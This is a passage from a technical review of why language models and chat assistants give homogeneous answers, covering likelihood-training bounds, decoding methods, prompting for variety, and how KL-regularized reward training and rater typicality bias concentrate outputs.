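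But "close enough" can mean very close. At a KL divergence of 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. If the target has 10 equally likely answers, its collision probability is 0.1, so the model's is at most 0.2 and the model must offer at least 5 effective answers. If the target has 100 equally likely answers, its collision probability is 0.01, so the model's could be as high as 0.11, which guarantees only about 9 effective answers. Guaranteeing 50 would require a divergence of 0.0001. The bound is therefore weakest for prompts with many good answers, which are the ones where people notice homogeneity.

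The bound is even weaker for long answers, because their divergence adds up token by token. A 100-token answer with an average divergence of 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 1, at which the bound allows any collision probability. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge this and say the bound isn't informative for the long computer programs in one of their experiments.

One way around the problem is to compare ideas instead of exact texts. If we label each answer by its metaphor, the bound applies to the distribution of labels. The KL divergence between the model's labels and people's can't be larger than the divergence between their full texts. It may be much smaller, since a model could use the river metaphor as often as people do but phrase it differently. Checking this would require knowing how often people choose each metaphor.

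### Why limited data can push variety either way

A model learns from a limited sample, and another sample from the same source would have produced a slightly different model. Skobelev and colleagues consider what would happen if a developer repeated the training many times with fresh samples. They split the average gap in collision probability into three parts:

average of C(q) − C(p) = variance + squared bias + alignment

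The variance measures how much the model's probabilities change from one training run to the next. Suppose people choose a river and a thief equally often, so that two answers match half of the time. One run's sample contains more rivers, and its model outputs river 60% of the time. Another run's sample contains more thieves, and its model outputs thief 60% of the time. The two errors cancel on average, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time. Random errors therefore make individual models more repetitive even if training isn't biased towards either answer.

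The bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the runs. For answer x, the bias b(x) is the average probability that the models give to x minus x's share in the target. The squared bias, Σ b(x)², also can't be negative. The alignment term, 2Σ p(x)b(x), is positive if the errors mostly add probability to answers that are already common, and negative if they mostly take probability away from them.

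Here is how the terms work out for two imaginary models with the 60/30/10 target and no variance:

| Model's probabilities (river / thief / weaver) | Squared bias | Alignment | Total gap | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5 | +0.015 | +0.080 | +0.095 | 1.21 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | +0.020 | −0.100 | −0.080 | 0.83 |

The first model is too uniform and the second is too varied, although their errors are similar in size. So knowing that a model learned from too little data isn't enough to predict the direction of its error, which also depends on where the model started and what it still gets wrong.

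If two models learn from separate samples, the average chance that their answers match is C(p) plus the squared bias and the alignment term. There is no variance term because their random errors are independent. Limited data can therefore make each model repeat itself more without making different models' answers match more often. However, commercial models probably share much of their data, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

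### A test with invented languages

To measure all three terms, Skobelev and colleagues needed a target whose probabilities they knew exactly, so they invented two artificial languages. In both, a fixed formula determines the probability of each next token from the 16 tokens before it. For each language, they trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. Every model had its own random sample of text.

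The models for the first language started from random parameters, so their initial predictions were spread widely over the vocabulary. The models for the second language had already learned to concentrate their predictions on 32 of that language's most common tokens. This artificially imitates a pretrained model that already strongly favours some outputs.

| | Random start | Start concentrated on common tokens |
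|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,024 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| Model size | 6.1 million parameters | 28 million parameters |
| Training sequences | 32,000 to 1 million | 500 to 1 million |
| Collision ratio before training | 0.24 | 5.2 |
| Collision ratio with the smallest sample | Below 1 | 4.5 |
| Alignment term after training | Negative at every sample size | Positive only from about 2,300 to 21,500 sequences |

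With a random start and the smallest samples, the models were too varied, because they hadn't learned to favour the language's common tokens strongly enough. But at most sample sizes they were too uniform. The alignment term was still negative, but the variance and squared bias outweighed it.

When data were scarce, the models that started with a concentrated distribution produced outputs that were much too alike, but surprisingly little of this came from alignment with the common tokens. Even where the alignment term was positive, it accounted for at most 31% of the excess. With 500 sequences, the variance alone was about 3.9 times the language's collision probability, and the other two terms together were slightly negative. Samples from two different models would therefore have matched only about 0.6 times as often as two samples from the language, although two samples from the same model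 matched 4.5 times as often.

This partly supports the critics of likelihood training, since models trained on limited data did tend to be too uniform. But the main cause was random error, which more data from the same source reduces, rather than a general pull towards the most common answer. In both languages, variety moved towards the correct level as the samples grew. The same researchers also saw this when they fine-tuned existing models on survey answers and computer programs.

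The experiment can't isolate the effect of the starting point, because the two settings also differed in language and model size. The languages are also much simpler than English. A small model could represent the first one perfectly, so the results don't include errors caused by a lack of capacity.

Skobelev and colleagues also used the first language to check how tight their bounds are. They tested a sharper bound, based on the squared differences between probabilities, in 150,000 contexts. The actual error never exceeded this bound, and the median error was 14% of it. The KL bound was looser still. Even at the smallest KL divergence in these contexts, 0.035, it allowed the collision probability to be off by almost 0.19. The language's own collision probability averaged only 0.007, so a model could have stayed within the KL bound while repeating itself more than 25 times as often as it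 should.

### How close do real models come?

The bound is too loose to show that actual base models have the right amount of variety. The best direct evidence comes from factual questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and mathematics questions, with five examples in each prompt, and sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They grouped answers with the same meaning, recorded the share of the most common answer, and checked how often that answer was correct.

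If likelihood training exaggerated the leading answer, that answer's share of the samples should be higher than its accuracy. For example, on questions where the leading answer made up 70% of the samples, it might be right only 60% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the two figures matched closely in nearly every test of base models that answered directly, even models with fewer than a billion parameters. When base models worked through mathematics problems step by step, the leading answer's share was lower than its accuracy. Most of the overconfident models had been through post-training.

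Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why this should happen. A model that gives its leading answers a probability of 70% when they are right 60% of the time could reduce its average penalty by lowering those probabilities. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment, based only on the leading answer's current probability, would reduce the penalty. Training should make improvements this simple as long as the model can predict from the question alone how its answers are likely to be distributed, though this last step is a conjecture supported by experiments.

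This is good evidence against a general tendency to inflate the most common answer. It is weaker evidence about metaphors and stories, because each test question had one correct answer. A model could accurately estimate its chance of naming the right capital city and still be wrong about how many ways people describe time.

Models may also make larger errors on open-ended prompts. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that contexts with many possible next tokens are harder to learn. In its simplified model of a network's final layer, a context with k equally likely continuations takes up about k times as much capacity as a context with only one. Training on such contexts is also noisier, because each example shows only one of the k continuations.

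They tested this by training a small model on text generated from the word statistics of a collection of simple stories, so that they knew the true probabilities. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model did worse on those with more possible continuations. It typically erred by giving some probability to words that never followed the context in the source, which made its output too varied. In the decomposition, this is negative alignment. Suppose ten continuations are equally likely, and a model treats them equally but spreads 20% of its probability over thousands of others. Its collision probability is 0.064 instead of 0.1, a ratio of 0.64.

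A real base model also did worse in ambiguous contexts. Zucchet and colleagues compared the one-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model, and found that their predictions differed more where there were more plausible continuations. The larger model is only a stand-in for the true distribution of language, so the comparison doesn't measure the full error of either model. Zucchet and colleagues expect larger models to reduce the problem but never remove it completely.

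Small errors also accumulate over a long answer, because each generated token becomes part of the context for the next. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a worst-case limit that grows with the length of the text, and concludes that a small prediction error may do little to constrain what a model generates. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found that long texts sampled from base models are too random rather than too predictable, and that larger models are hardly better on ordinary prose. At close to the rate of improvement they measured, a tenfold reduction in the error would take about ten billion times as much data.

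These studies suggest that base models are more likely to produce text too unlike human writing than to repeat its most common phrases. They don't rule out that a model favours the most common idea on particular prompts, since a story can be full of strange sentences and still have the usual plot.

Everything so far also assumes that the system samples from the model's learned probabilities. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that random sampling reproduces the true distribution if the learned probabilities converge to the true ones, but other decoding methods need not. If a model learned the 60/30/10 split perfectly and gave each answer as a single token, greedy decoding would still produce a river every time, giving a collision ratio of 2.2.

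## How much variety is lost when text is generated, and how much can be recovered there?

Greedy decoding, low temperatures and nucleus sampling all take probability away from less probable tokens, whereas ancestral sampling leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. The loss at a single token is usually small, but losses accumulate over the many tokens in an answer. In the textbook example, nucleus sampling with p at 0.9 dropped only "that", which had a probability of 0.08. If an answer had ten positions like this one, 57% of the answers from ancestral sampling would contain at least one dropped word, and nucleus sampling could never produce those answers. With 50 such positions, the figure would be 98%.

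The effect of a low temperature compounds in the same way. Suppose an answer depends on ten independent choices, each split 60/40. Ancestral sampling then gives about 690 effective answers. At a temperature of 0.5, each split becomes 69/31 and the effective number falls to about 260. These calculations count every change of wording as a new answer, so they exaggerate how much variety of ideas is lost.

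Developers accept the loss of variety because mistakes also compound as a model generates text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that the words GPT-2 generated became harder to predict as a text went on, whereas a well-calibrated model would keep them equally predictable. Larger models are hardly better in this respect, and Cao and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people still truncate the distribution about as much when they use them. However, the truncated probabilities fit human text less well.

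### How much variety do models lose compared with their training data?

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), Wu and Farnia compared three open models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with their training text. They took prefixes of three to five tokens from each model's corpus, and the two to four tokens that followed. They then had that model continue the same prefixes and compared 20,000 of its continuations with the real ones.

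Their main measure is the Conditional Vendi score, which excludes variety that comes from the prefixes. It doesn't need several human continuations of the same prefix, which a corpus rarely contains.

| | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Ancestral sampling | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |
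| Share of the greedy gap that remains under ancestral sampling | 34% | 24% | 27% |

With OLMo, greedy decoding falls 119.7 short of the training data and ancestral sampling falls 41.3 short, so about a third of the gap remains with ancestral sampling. Because ancestral sampling uses the model's learned probabilities unchanged, the remaining gap must come from those probabilities. For the other two models, about a quarter of the gap remains.

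Few systems use greedy decoding, so the comparison with nucleus sampling is more relevant in practice. Switching from nucleus to ancestral sampling closes only about 20% of the remaining gap for OLMo and about 30% for the other two. So at ordinary settings, most of the gap in these models doesn't come from nucleus sampling's cut-off.

The measure treats similar prefixes as partly the same, so it counts some of the variety between prefixes as variety within them. The scores therefore can't be read as numbers of answers per prompt. Greedy decoding, for example, scores 219 with OLMo even though it gives exactly one continuation per prefix. For the same reason, it would be misleading to say that OLMo loses only 12% of its variety under ancestral sampling. The last row of the table roughly corrects for this by measuring from the greedy score.

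Wu and Farnia found a similar pattern with a simpler check, counting the countries that OLMo's continuations mentioned. The training text had an entropy-based effective number of 54 countries, compared with 42 under ancestral sampling, 37 under nucleus sampling and 27 under greedy decoding. Ancestral sampling therefore fell short of the training text by 12, almost half of greedy decoding's shortfall of 27. Under greedy decoding, the UK and the United States each received about 20% of the mentions, compared with 8.4% and 4.3% in the training text.

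Two to four tokens are too few to express much of an idea, so the researchers also tested continuations of 16 to 64 tokens. The training text scored higher than the models in every combination of model, length and decoding method. The gap was widest when the prefix was short and allowed many different continuations. When GPT-Neo generated 64 tokens after an eight-token prefix, ancestral sampling scored 495 and the training text scored 559. When it generated 16 tokens after a 32-token prefix, ancestral sampling scored 506 and the training text 514. OLMo-3-7B, a newer and larger model, scored 12% below the training text on the original test, the same shortfall as its smaller predecessor.

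Image generators have a similar gap, so the loss of variety isn't limited to systems that write text one token at a time. Real photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes, scored 54.2, while generated pictures of the same classes scored between 17.0 and 50.0, depending on the generator.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that base models are, if anything, too random. Length may be part of the explanation, since the drift towards randomness builds up as a text gets longer and most of these continuations are very short. A model could also give too much probability to thousands of odd tokens and still mention the UK too often. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

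### Why a better cut-off can't restore all of it

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a better cut-off isn't the answer when a model's probabilities contain more variety than its output, because the probabilities have two faults. One is poor order calibration, which means tokens leading to valid answers don't always rank above tokens leading to invalid ones. The other is poor shape calibration, which means a few valid tokens hold most of the probability while a long tail mixes rare valid tokens with invalid ones.

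To test the ranking, the researchers stopped a model partway through an answer and listed its candidates for the next token. They added each candidate in turn, let the model finish the answer by greedy decoding, and had another model judge whether the result was valid. In a story by Qwen3.5-35B, valid tokens appeared far down a list of 80,000 candidates, with invalid ones in between. Any cut-off must therefore either include invalid tokens or exclude valid ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

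Next, they restricted the first two tokens of each answer to those that had passed this test, then let the models continue as usual. The answers had an average embedding diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard cut-off and 0.25 for nucleus sampling. (Each standard method used the settings that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80% of answers valid.) The scores varied widely from case to case, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result suggests that the model's distribution contained usable alternatives that the cut-offs failed to reach.

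Sometimes a model ranks all the valid tokens first but gives most of them too little probability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's assistants, did this when asked to name a random US state. The researchers gave the decoder the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were. Keeping that many of the top-ranked tokens and adjusting the temperature gave complete variety with no invalid answers.

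One of their theorems shows how much variety a badly shaped probability distribution can lose, even when it ranks tokens perfectly. Suppose an answer contains ten choices with two valid options each, so there are 1,024 valid answers. Suppose also that each token in the ranking is a tenth as likely as the one above it. Invalid tokens then hold only 1% of the probability at each choice, and about 90% of answers are valid. But the two valid options split 91/9, so the entropy-based effective number of valid answers is only about 21. According to the theorem, as the limit on invalid answers becomes stricter, the share of valid answers that the model effectively uses at least halves with each such choice.

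This study sets a demanding standard by treating all valid answers as equally desirable. Human writers don't choose evenly between a river and a weaver, and a model that copied their 60/30/10 split exactly would count as miscalibrated. So the study is better evidence about what stops decoding from restoring variety than about whether models are narrower than their data. It also doesn't establish which stage of training causes the faults.

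### What a higher temperature gains and costs

Raising the temperature gives rare options more probability, whether they are good or bad. Suppose a model gives "river" a probability of 90%, "thief" 5% and "weaver" 4%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, "thief" rises to only 6%, while the unsuitable tokens rise to 46% in total. The good alternatives gain very little because there are so few of them.

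In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on Infinity-Chat requests and story requests. They calculated a Vendi score for each prompt, counting only answers whose quality was above 95% of the model's usual average on that prompt. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with 128 answers per prompt. At the higher temperatures, they also restricted the model to choosing from the 10 or 20 most probable tokens. The two columns use different versions of the score, so scores can be compared only within a column.

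| Setting | Infinity-Chat requests | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 |
| Temperature 3, top 10 tokens | 3.28 | 3.07 |
| Temperature 3, top 20 tokens | 3.46 | 0.44 |
| Temperature 5, top 10 tokens | 3.19 | 0.31 |
| Temperature 5, top 20 tokens | 2.15 | 0.03 |

A high temperature brings a modest gain on Infinity-Chat requests, but the quality of the stories drops sharply because the model has many more chances to pick a bad token in a long text. In a larger test, even a temperature of 1.5 barely raised the story score (from 6.26 to 6.32), and it cut the share of stories that passed the quality test from 75% to 52%.

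Wu and Farnia asked instead whether some temperature would give OLMo the same variety as its training data. A temperature of about 1.9 came close, but about 7% of the output then fell outside the range of real continuations. When they generated ten continuations of each prefix and gave the less common ones more weight, only about 2% fell outside that range.

They also report that the reweighted text was easier for another language model to predict than the high-temperature text, and they treat this as a sign of quality. But the reweighted text was also much easier to predict than the real text, with an average penalty of 3.71 against 4.68. The high-temperature text was closer to the real text, at 4.94, so it isn't clear that reweighting matches the training data better overall.

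The limits of temperature are even clearer for assistants. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that instruction-tuned models still gave similar answers to open-ended prompts at high temperatures. Geng and colleagues couldn't change the temperature of two leading models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while thinking mode was on.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

Jiang and colleagues relied on min-p when they called for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p was a poor test. They reanalyzed human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no sign that it increases variety, so its failure is little evidence about other methods.

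They tested changes to the prompt instead. They wrote five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time" before seeing any results, and tried them on 15 models and 12 topics, with 50 answers each time. In the most effective version, they told the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. In another, they asked it to work out which metaphor most language models would choose and then pick a different one.

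All five versions increased the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the answers' embeddings spread across. With the poet prompt, it rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for the average model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models together. The answers to this prompt were the shortest, so extra length can't explain the gain.

The effect on ideas was smaller. With the two most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 34%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but with only twelve topics that could easily be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify also roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes both figures harder to interpret. So rewording made the most common idea less dominant, but there is no good evidence that it produced many more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues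 also didn't establish whether the new metaphors were any good.

Another approach is to ask for several answers at once. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues used a prompt that asks the model for five responses, each with a numerical probability, sampled at random either from its full distribution or only from responses with probabilities below 0.10. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, whereas a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives a typical distribution, which should resemble the one it learned in pretraining.

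In creative writing, this raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. People noticed the difference too. Annotators rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these average results:

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

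For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities added little there, but seem to have mattered more for poems and stories. The method also worked on factual questions with at least 20 correct answers, where it found more of the correct answers and almost all of its answers were still right.

Later comparisons found less benefit from asking models to state probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, it covered 90% of the correct ones if simply asked for all of them, and 84% if it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model did about equally well either way. *Creative Priming* (2026) found that a version of the method that asks for unlikely answers reduced quality. The judge's average score fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano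 and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4.

Geng and colleagues compared several of these methods on newer models, with 256 answers per prompt and the same quality test as before:

| Method | Opus 4.8, Infinity-Chat | Opus 4.8, stories | GPT-5.5, Infinity-Chat | GPT-5.5, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 1.84 | 5.53 | 1.94 | 5.27 |
| List with probabilities | 4.10 | 6.91 | 5.11 | 8.18 |
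| Plain list | 7.87 | 5.65 | 7.19 | 6.63 |
| Randomly chosen persona | 5.54 | 8.37 | 3.22 | 6.73 |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 11.84 | 9.87 | 11.10 |

A plain list beats a list with probabilities on Infinity-Chat requests, perhaps because the researchers tuned the length of the list. It does worse on stories, where only 19% of Opus 4.8's list entries passed the quality test. Models apparently write worse stories when they write many in one response.

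Gacha Decoding, the researchers' own method, avoids long lists of finished answers. The model first identifies the choices that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. It then lists a few dozen options for the first choice, a random number generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next choice based on that pick. It writes the answer only after all the choices have been made. The method takes several calls to the model for each answer, and on Infinity-Chat requests it lowered the share of Opus 4.8's answers that passed the quality test from 95% to 80%.

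The random number generator was essential because models can list many good alternatives but are bad at choosing among them evenly. When Opus 4.8 picked from its own lists instead, its score on Infinity-Chat requests fell from 10.6 to 5.3, because it tended to choose options near the middle. Randomness in token sampling hardly mattered. Switching GPT-OSS-120B to greedy decoding reduced its score only from 10.1 to 9.6.

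### Had the models already learned the missing answers?

A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so any variety it brings out must draw on what the model has already learned. If a model usually answers "river" but answers "glacier" when the prompt is reworded, a lack of glaciers in its training data can't explain why it didn't give that answer before.

The clearest case is Tulu 3, an open assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's poems scored 45.4% for diversity. After preference optimisation, the assistant scored only 10.8% when asked for one poem at a time, less than a quarter of the base model's score. When asked for several poems and the probability of each, it scored about 30%, or two thirds of the base model's score. Both models had learned from the same pretraining data, so that data can't explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues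 attribute it mainly to the preferences of the people who rate answers in post-training.

Models may even retain information about roughly how common each answer is in their training data. When asked for a single US state, they kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet listed the states with probabilities, its figures had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus. That is about as far as a 78/20/2 split is from 60/30/10. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in for it.

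The variety that OLMo loses under ancestral sampling was also in its training data, since Wu and Farnia measured the loss against that data. The model didn't fully learn the variety, or at least didn't give it enough probability.

None of this covers ideas that no prompt brings out. A model can list only what it has learned or can put together from what it has learned, so a corpus with more metaphors could still lengthen the list. Asking for unusual answers also changes the request. The glacier metaphor may appear in the training data mostly where writers were trying to be original, and the river metaphor in ordinary texts. Prompting would then show that the model has learned both metaphors, but not that it has learned how often people use each when nobody asks for originality. Training data with more varied answers to ordinary requests might still change what the model gives by default.

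## Why are chat assistants more uniform than the base models they come from?

Zhang and colleagues measured a drop in the diversity of Tulu 3's poems from 45.4% to 10.8%. SFT lowered the score to 20.8%, about 70% of the total loss, and preference optimisation then roughly halved what remained. The size of the SFT loss is less certain, because a base model doesn't answer requests the way an assistant does, which makes a fair comparison difficult. The mathematics of preference optimisation is better understood, and it shows that output can narrow even when training works exactly as intended.

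### How rewards concentrate output

If only the reward model's score mattered in RLHF, the ideal assistant would give its highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the assistant as it was after SFT. For a given prompt, training maximises

average reward − β KL(model‖reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Write p_ref(x) for the reference model's probability of answer x, and R(x) for its reward. The best possible model then has the probabilities

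q\*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as β log Z − β KL(model‖q\*). Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when the model matches q\* exactly. DPO aims at the same optimum.

For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out:

q\*(a)/q\*(b) = [p_ref(a)/p_ref(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β)

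Small differences in reward therefore become large differences in probability. Suppose the reference model finds two metaphors equally likely, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. If β is 1, the favoured metaphor gets 52% of their combined probability. If β is 0.1, it gets 73%, and if β is 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, the favoured metaphor would be more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

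The favoured answer needn't be the one that was most common to begin with. Suppose the reference model splits 60/30/10 between a river, a thief and a weaver, and the reward model gives the weaver 0.6 and the other two 0.5. The formula gives these results:

| Model | River | Thief | Weaver | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.2 |
| β = 1 | 59% | 30% | 11% | 2.2 |
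| β = 0.1 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 2.6 |
| β = 0.05 | 37% | 18% | 45% | 2.7 |
| β = 0.02 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 1.1 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% | 1.0 |

Gentle training increases variety here because it makes a rare answer more common. Stronger training removes nearly all variety, and the model repeats what used to be its least common answer. GX-Chen and colleagues saw a similar switch in a simulation where a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the rarer answer would become the more common one once β fell below about 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

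This problem differs from the one critics of likelihood training describe. Likelihood training rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, whereas reward training has only the reference model's proportions to match, and those have little effect when β is small. A reward model also gives almost any two answers slightly different scores, even if people would be equally happy with either, and training then strongly favors the higher-scoring one.

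### Why equally good answers can still disappear

On some tasks, such as mathematics, developers give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. For two correct answers, the exponential in the formula is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In theory, this kind of training should neither narrow nor widen the gap between common and rare correct answers.

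In practice the gap does widen. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They repeated the training with several values of β and different random seeds. All but one run ended with a model that gave only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) suggest that the uniformity comes from how training proceeds rather than where it ends. The model learns from answers it samples itself, so common answers get more of the training signal. In their simplified setting, the signal for each answer equals its probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average reward.

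Suppose a model answers "river" 60% of the time and "thief" 30%, and the other 10% of its answers are bad. If good answers earn a reward of 1 and bad ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.9, so "river" and "thief" both have an advantage of 0.1. But the push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.06 for "river" and 0.03 for "thief". If training follows their equation until bad answers have fallen to 1%, "river" rises to about 79% and "thief" drops to 20%. The ratio between them grows from two to one to about four to one, although both earn the same reward. The KL penalty works against this drift, but only weakly if β is small.

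*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason, which applies if the model can't reach the ideal distribution. Suppose the reference model outputs "river" 50% of the time, "thief" 40% and a bad answer 10%. A model that gives both good answers can't get its error rate below 1%, while one that always answers "river" makes no errors. The varied model stays much closer to the reference (a KL divergence of 0.07, against 0.69), but its average reward is 0.99 instead of 1. The varied model has the better overall score when the penalty weight β is 0.1, but the repetitive one does when β is 0.01, because a weak penalty can let a small gain in reliability outweigh a large loss of variety.

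### Why reversing the KL penalty is not enough

GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the usual mode-seeking penalty, KL(model‖reference), with the mass-covering one, KL(reference‖model), doesn't solve the problem of uniform outputs. With either penalty, a language model is flexible enough to fit a target distribution with many peaks, but at common settings the target has only one.

The reversed penalty does lead to a different optimum:

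q\*(x) = β p_ref(x) / [Λ − R(x)]

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the river, thief and weaver example, the weaver gets 91% at β = 0.01 instead of 99.96%, and 99% at β = 0.001. The reversed penalty is therefore gentler, but the output still concentrates on the answer with the highest reward. As with the candle metaphor under likelihood training, a model can make an answer very rare at little cost. If two answers have the same reward, their ratio again stays as it was in the reference model.

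Likelihood training is mass-covering because it fits the model to samples from the target. Reward training has no such samples, only a reward and a penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that reversing the penalty doesn't make reward training equivalent to a mass-covering fit to any fixed target.

Some researchers still think changing the penalty could help. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that the field has neglected alternatives to the usual KL direction that could keep models from losing diversity when they are trained on checkable answers. The two positions may be compatible, because developers usually stop training before it reaches the optimum, and a gentler penalty could preserve more variety up to that point.

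### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues propose that the reward favours common answers because raters prefer familiar text, and they call this preference typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and what is easy to read, and to judge such text as more truthful. If raters choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, a reward model will learn to do the same.

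They model it by adding a term to the reward:

R(x) = R_true(x) + α log p_ref(x)

R_true is the answer's actual usefulness. The logarithm of its probability under the base model stands in for familiarity, since a model trained on a vast amount of text gives typical text a high probability. The number α measures how much raters care about familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

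exp(R(x)/β) = exp(R_true(x)/β) × p_ref(x)^(α/β)

and multiplying by p_ref(x) gives

q\*(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(1 + α/β) exp(R_true(x)/β)

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same for all, so training raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, the sharpening exponent, and rescales them. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the 60/30/10 split becomes 78/20/2, the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5. If α is ten times β, the exponent is 11 and the river's share rises to 99.95%. Unlike a preference for weavers, typicality bias always favours the answer that was already most likely.

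Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the bias is in the ratings themselves. A more accurate reward model doesn't help either, because it reproduces that bias more closely.

### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and calculated the average log-probability per token of each answer under two base models. They fitted a logistic regression to see how well the difference in log-probability predicted which answer people had rated more helpful.

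The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. Being one standard deviation more typical than the other answer multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates to between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also examined four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so the researchers just counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one, which was about 52% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets, so the bias isn't limited to human raters.

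This is good evidence that preferred answers tend to be more typical, but weaker evidence that people prefer them because they are familiar. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness. A badly organised answer is probably less typical and less helpful, so α may partly measure quality.

The estimate also can't go straight into the formula. The regression uses the average log-probability per token, while the exponent depends on the log-probability of the whole text. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a difference in the average is a hundredth of the difference in the total, so an α of 0.57 for the average corresponds to 0.0057 for the total. If the reward model uses the same scale as the regression, the exponent then depends on β like this:

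| β | Sharpening exponent | River's share, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 1.57 | 72% |
| 0.001 | 6.7 | 99% |

So the same measured typicality bias could have almost no effect or eliminate nearly every alternative, depending on a training setting that companies rarely disclose. The bias plausibly contributes to the uniformity of assistants, but these data don't show how much of that uniformity it explains.

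### Rewards that preserve variety

If the problem lies in the target, developers can change it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a method that changes the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In each batch of sampled answers, it selects those with a reward above some threshold. The one with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor. Every other selected answer gets the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of the ratio of the anchor's probability to its own.

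If the river, the thief and the weaver all pass the threshold, the river is the anchor. The thief is half as probable as the river and the weaver a sixth as probable, so their bonuses are β log 2 and β log 6. In the formula for the optimum, these bonuses multiply their probabilities by 2 and 6, which makes all three answers equally probable.

On the task of outputting 1 or 2, many of the MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. The researchers also trained a small Qwen3 chat model on requests from WildChat and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning methods:

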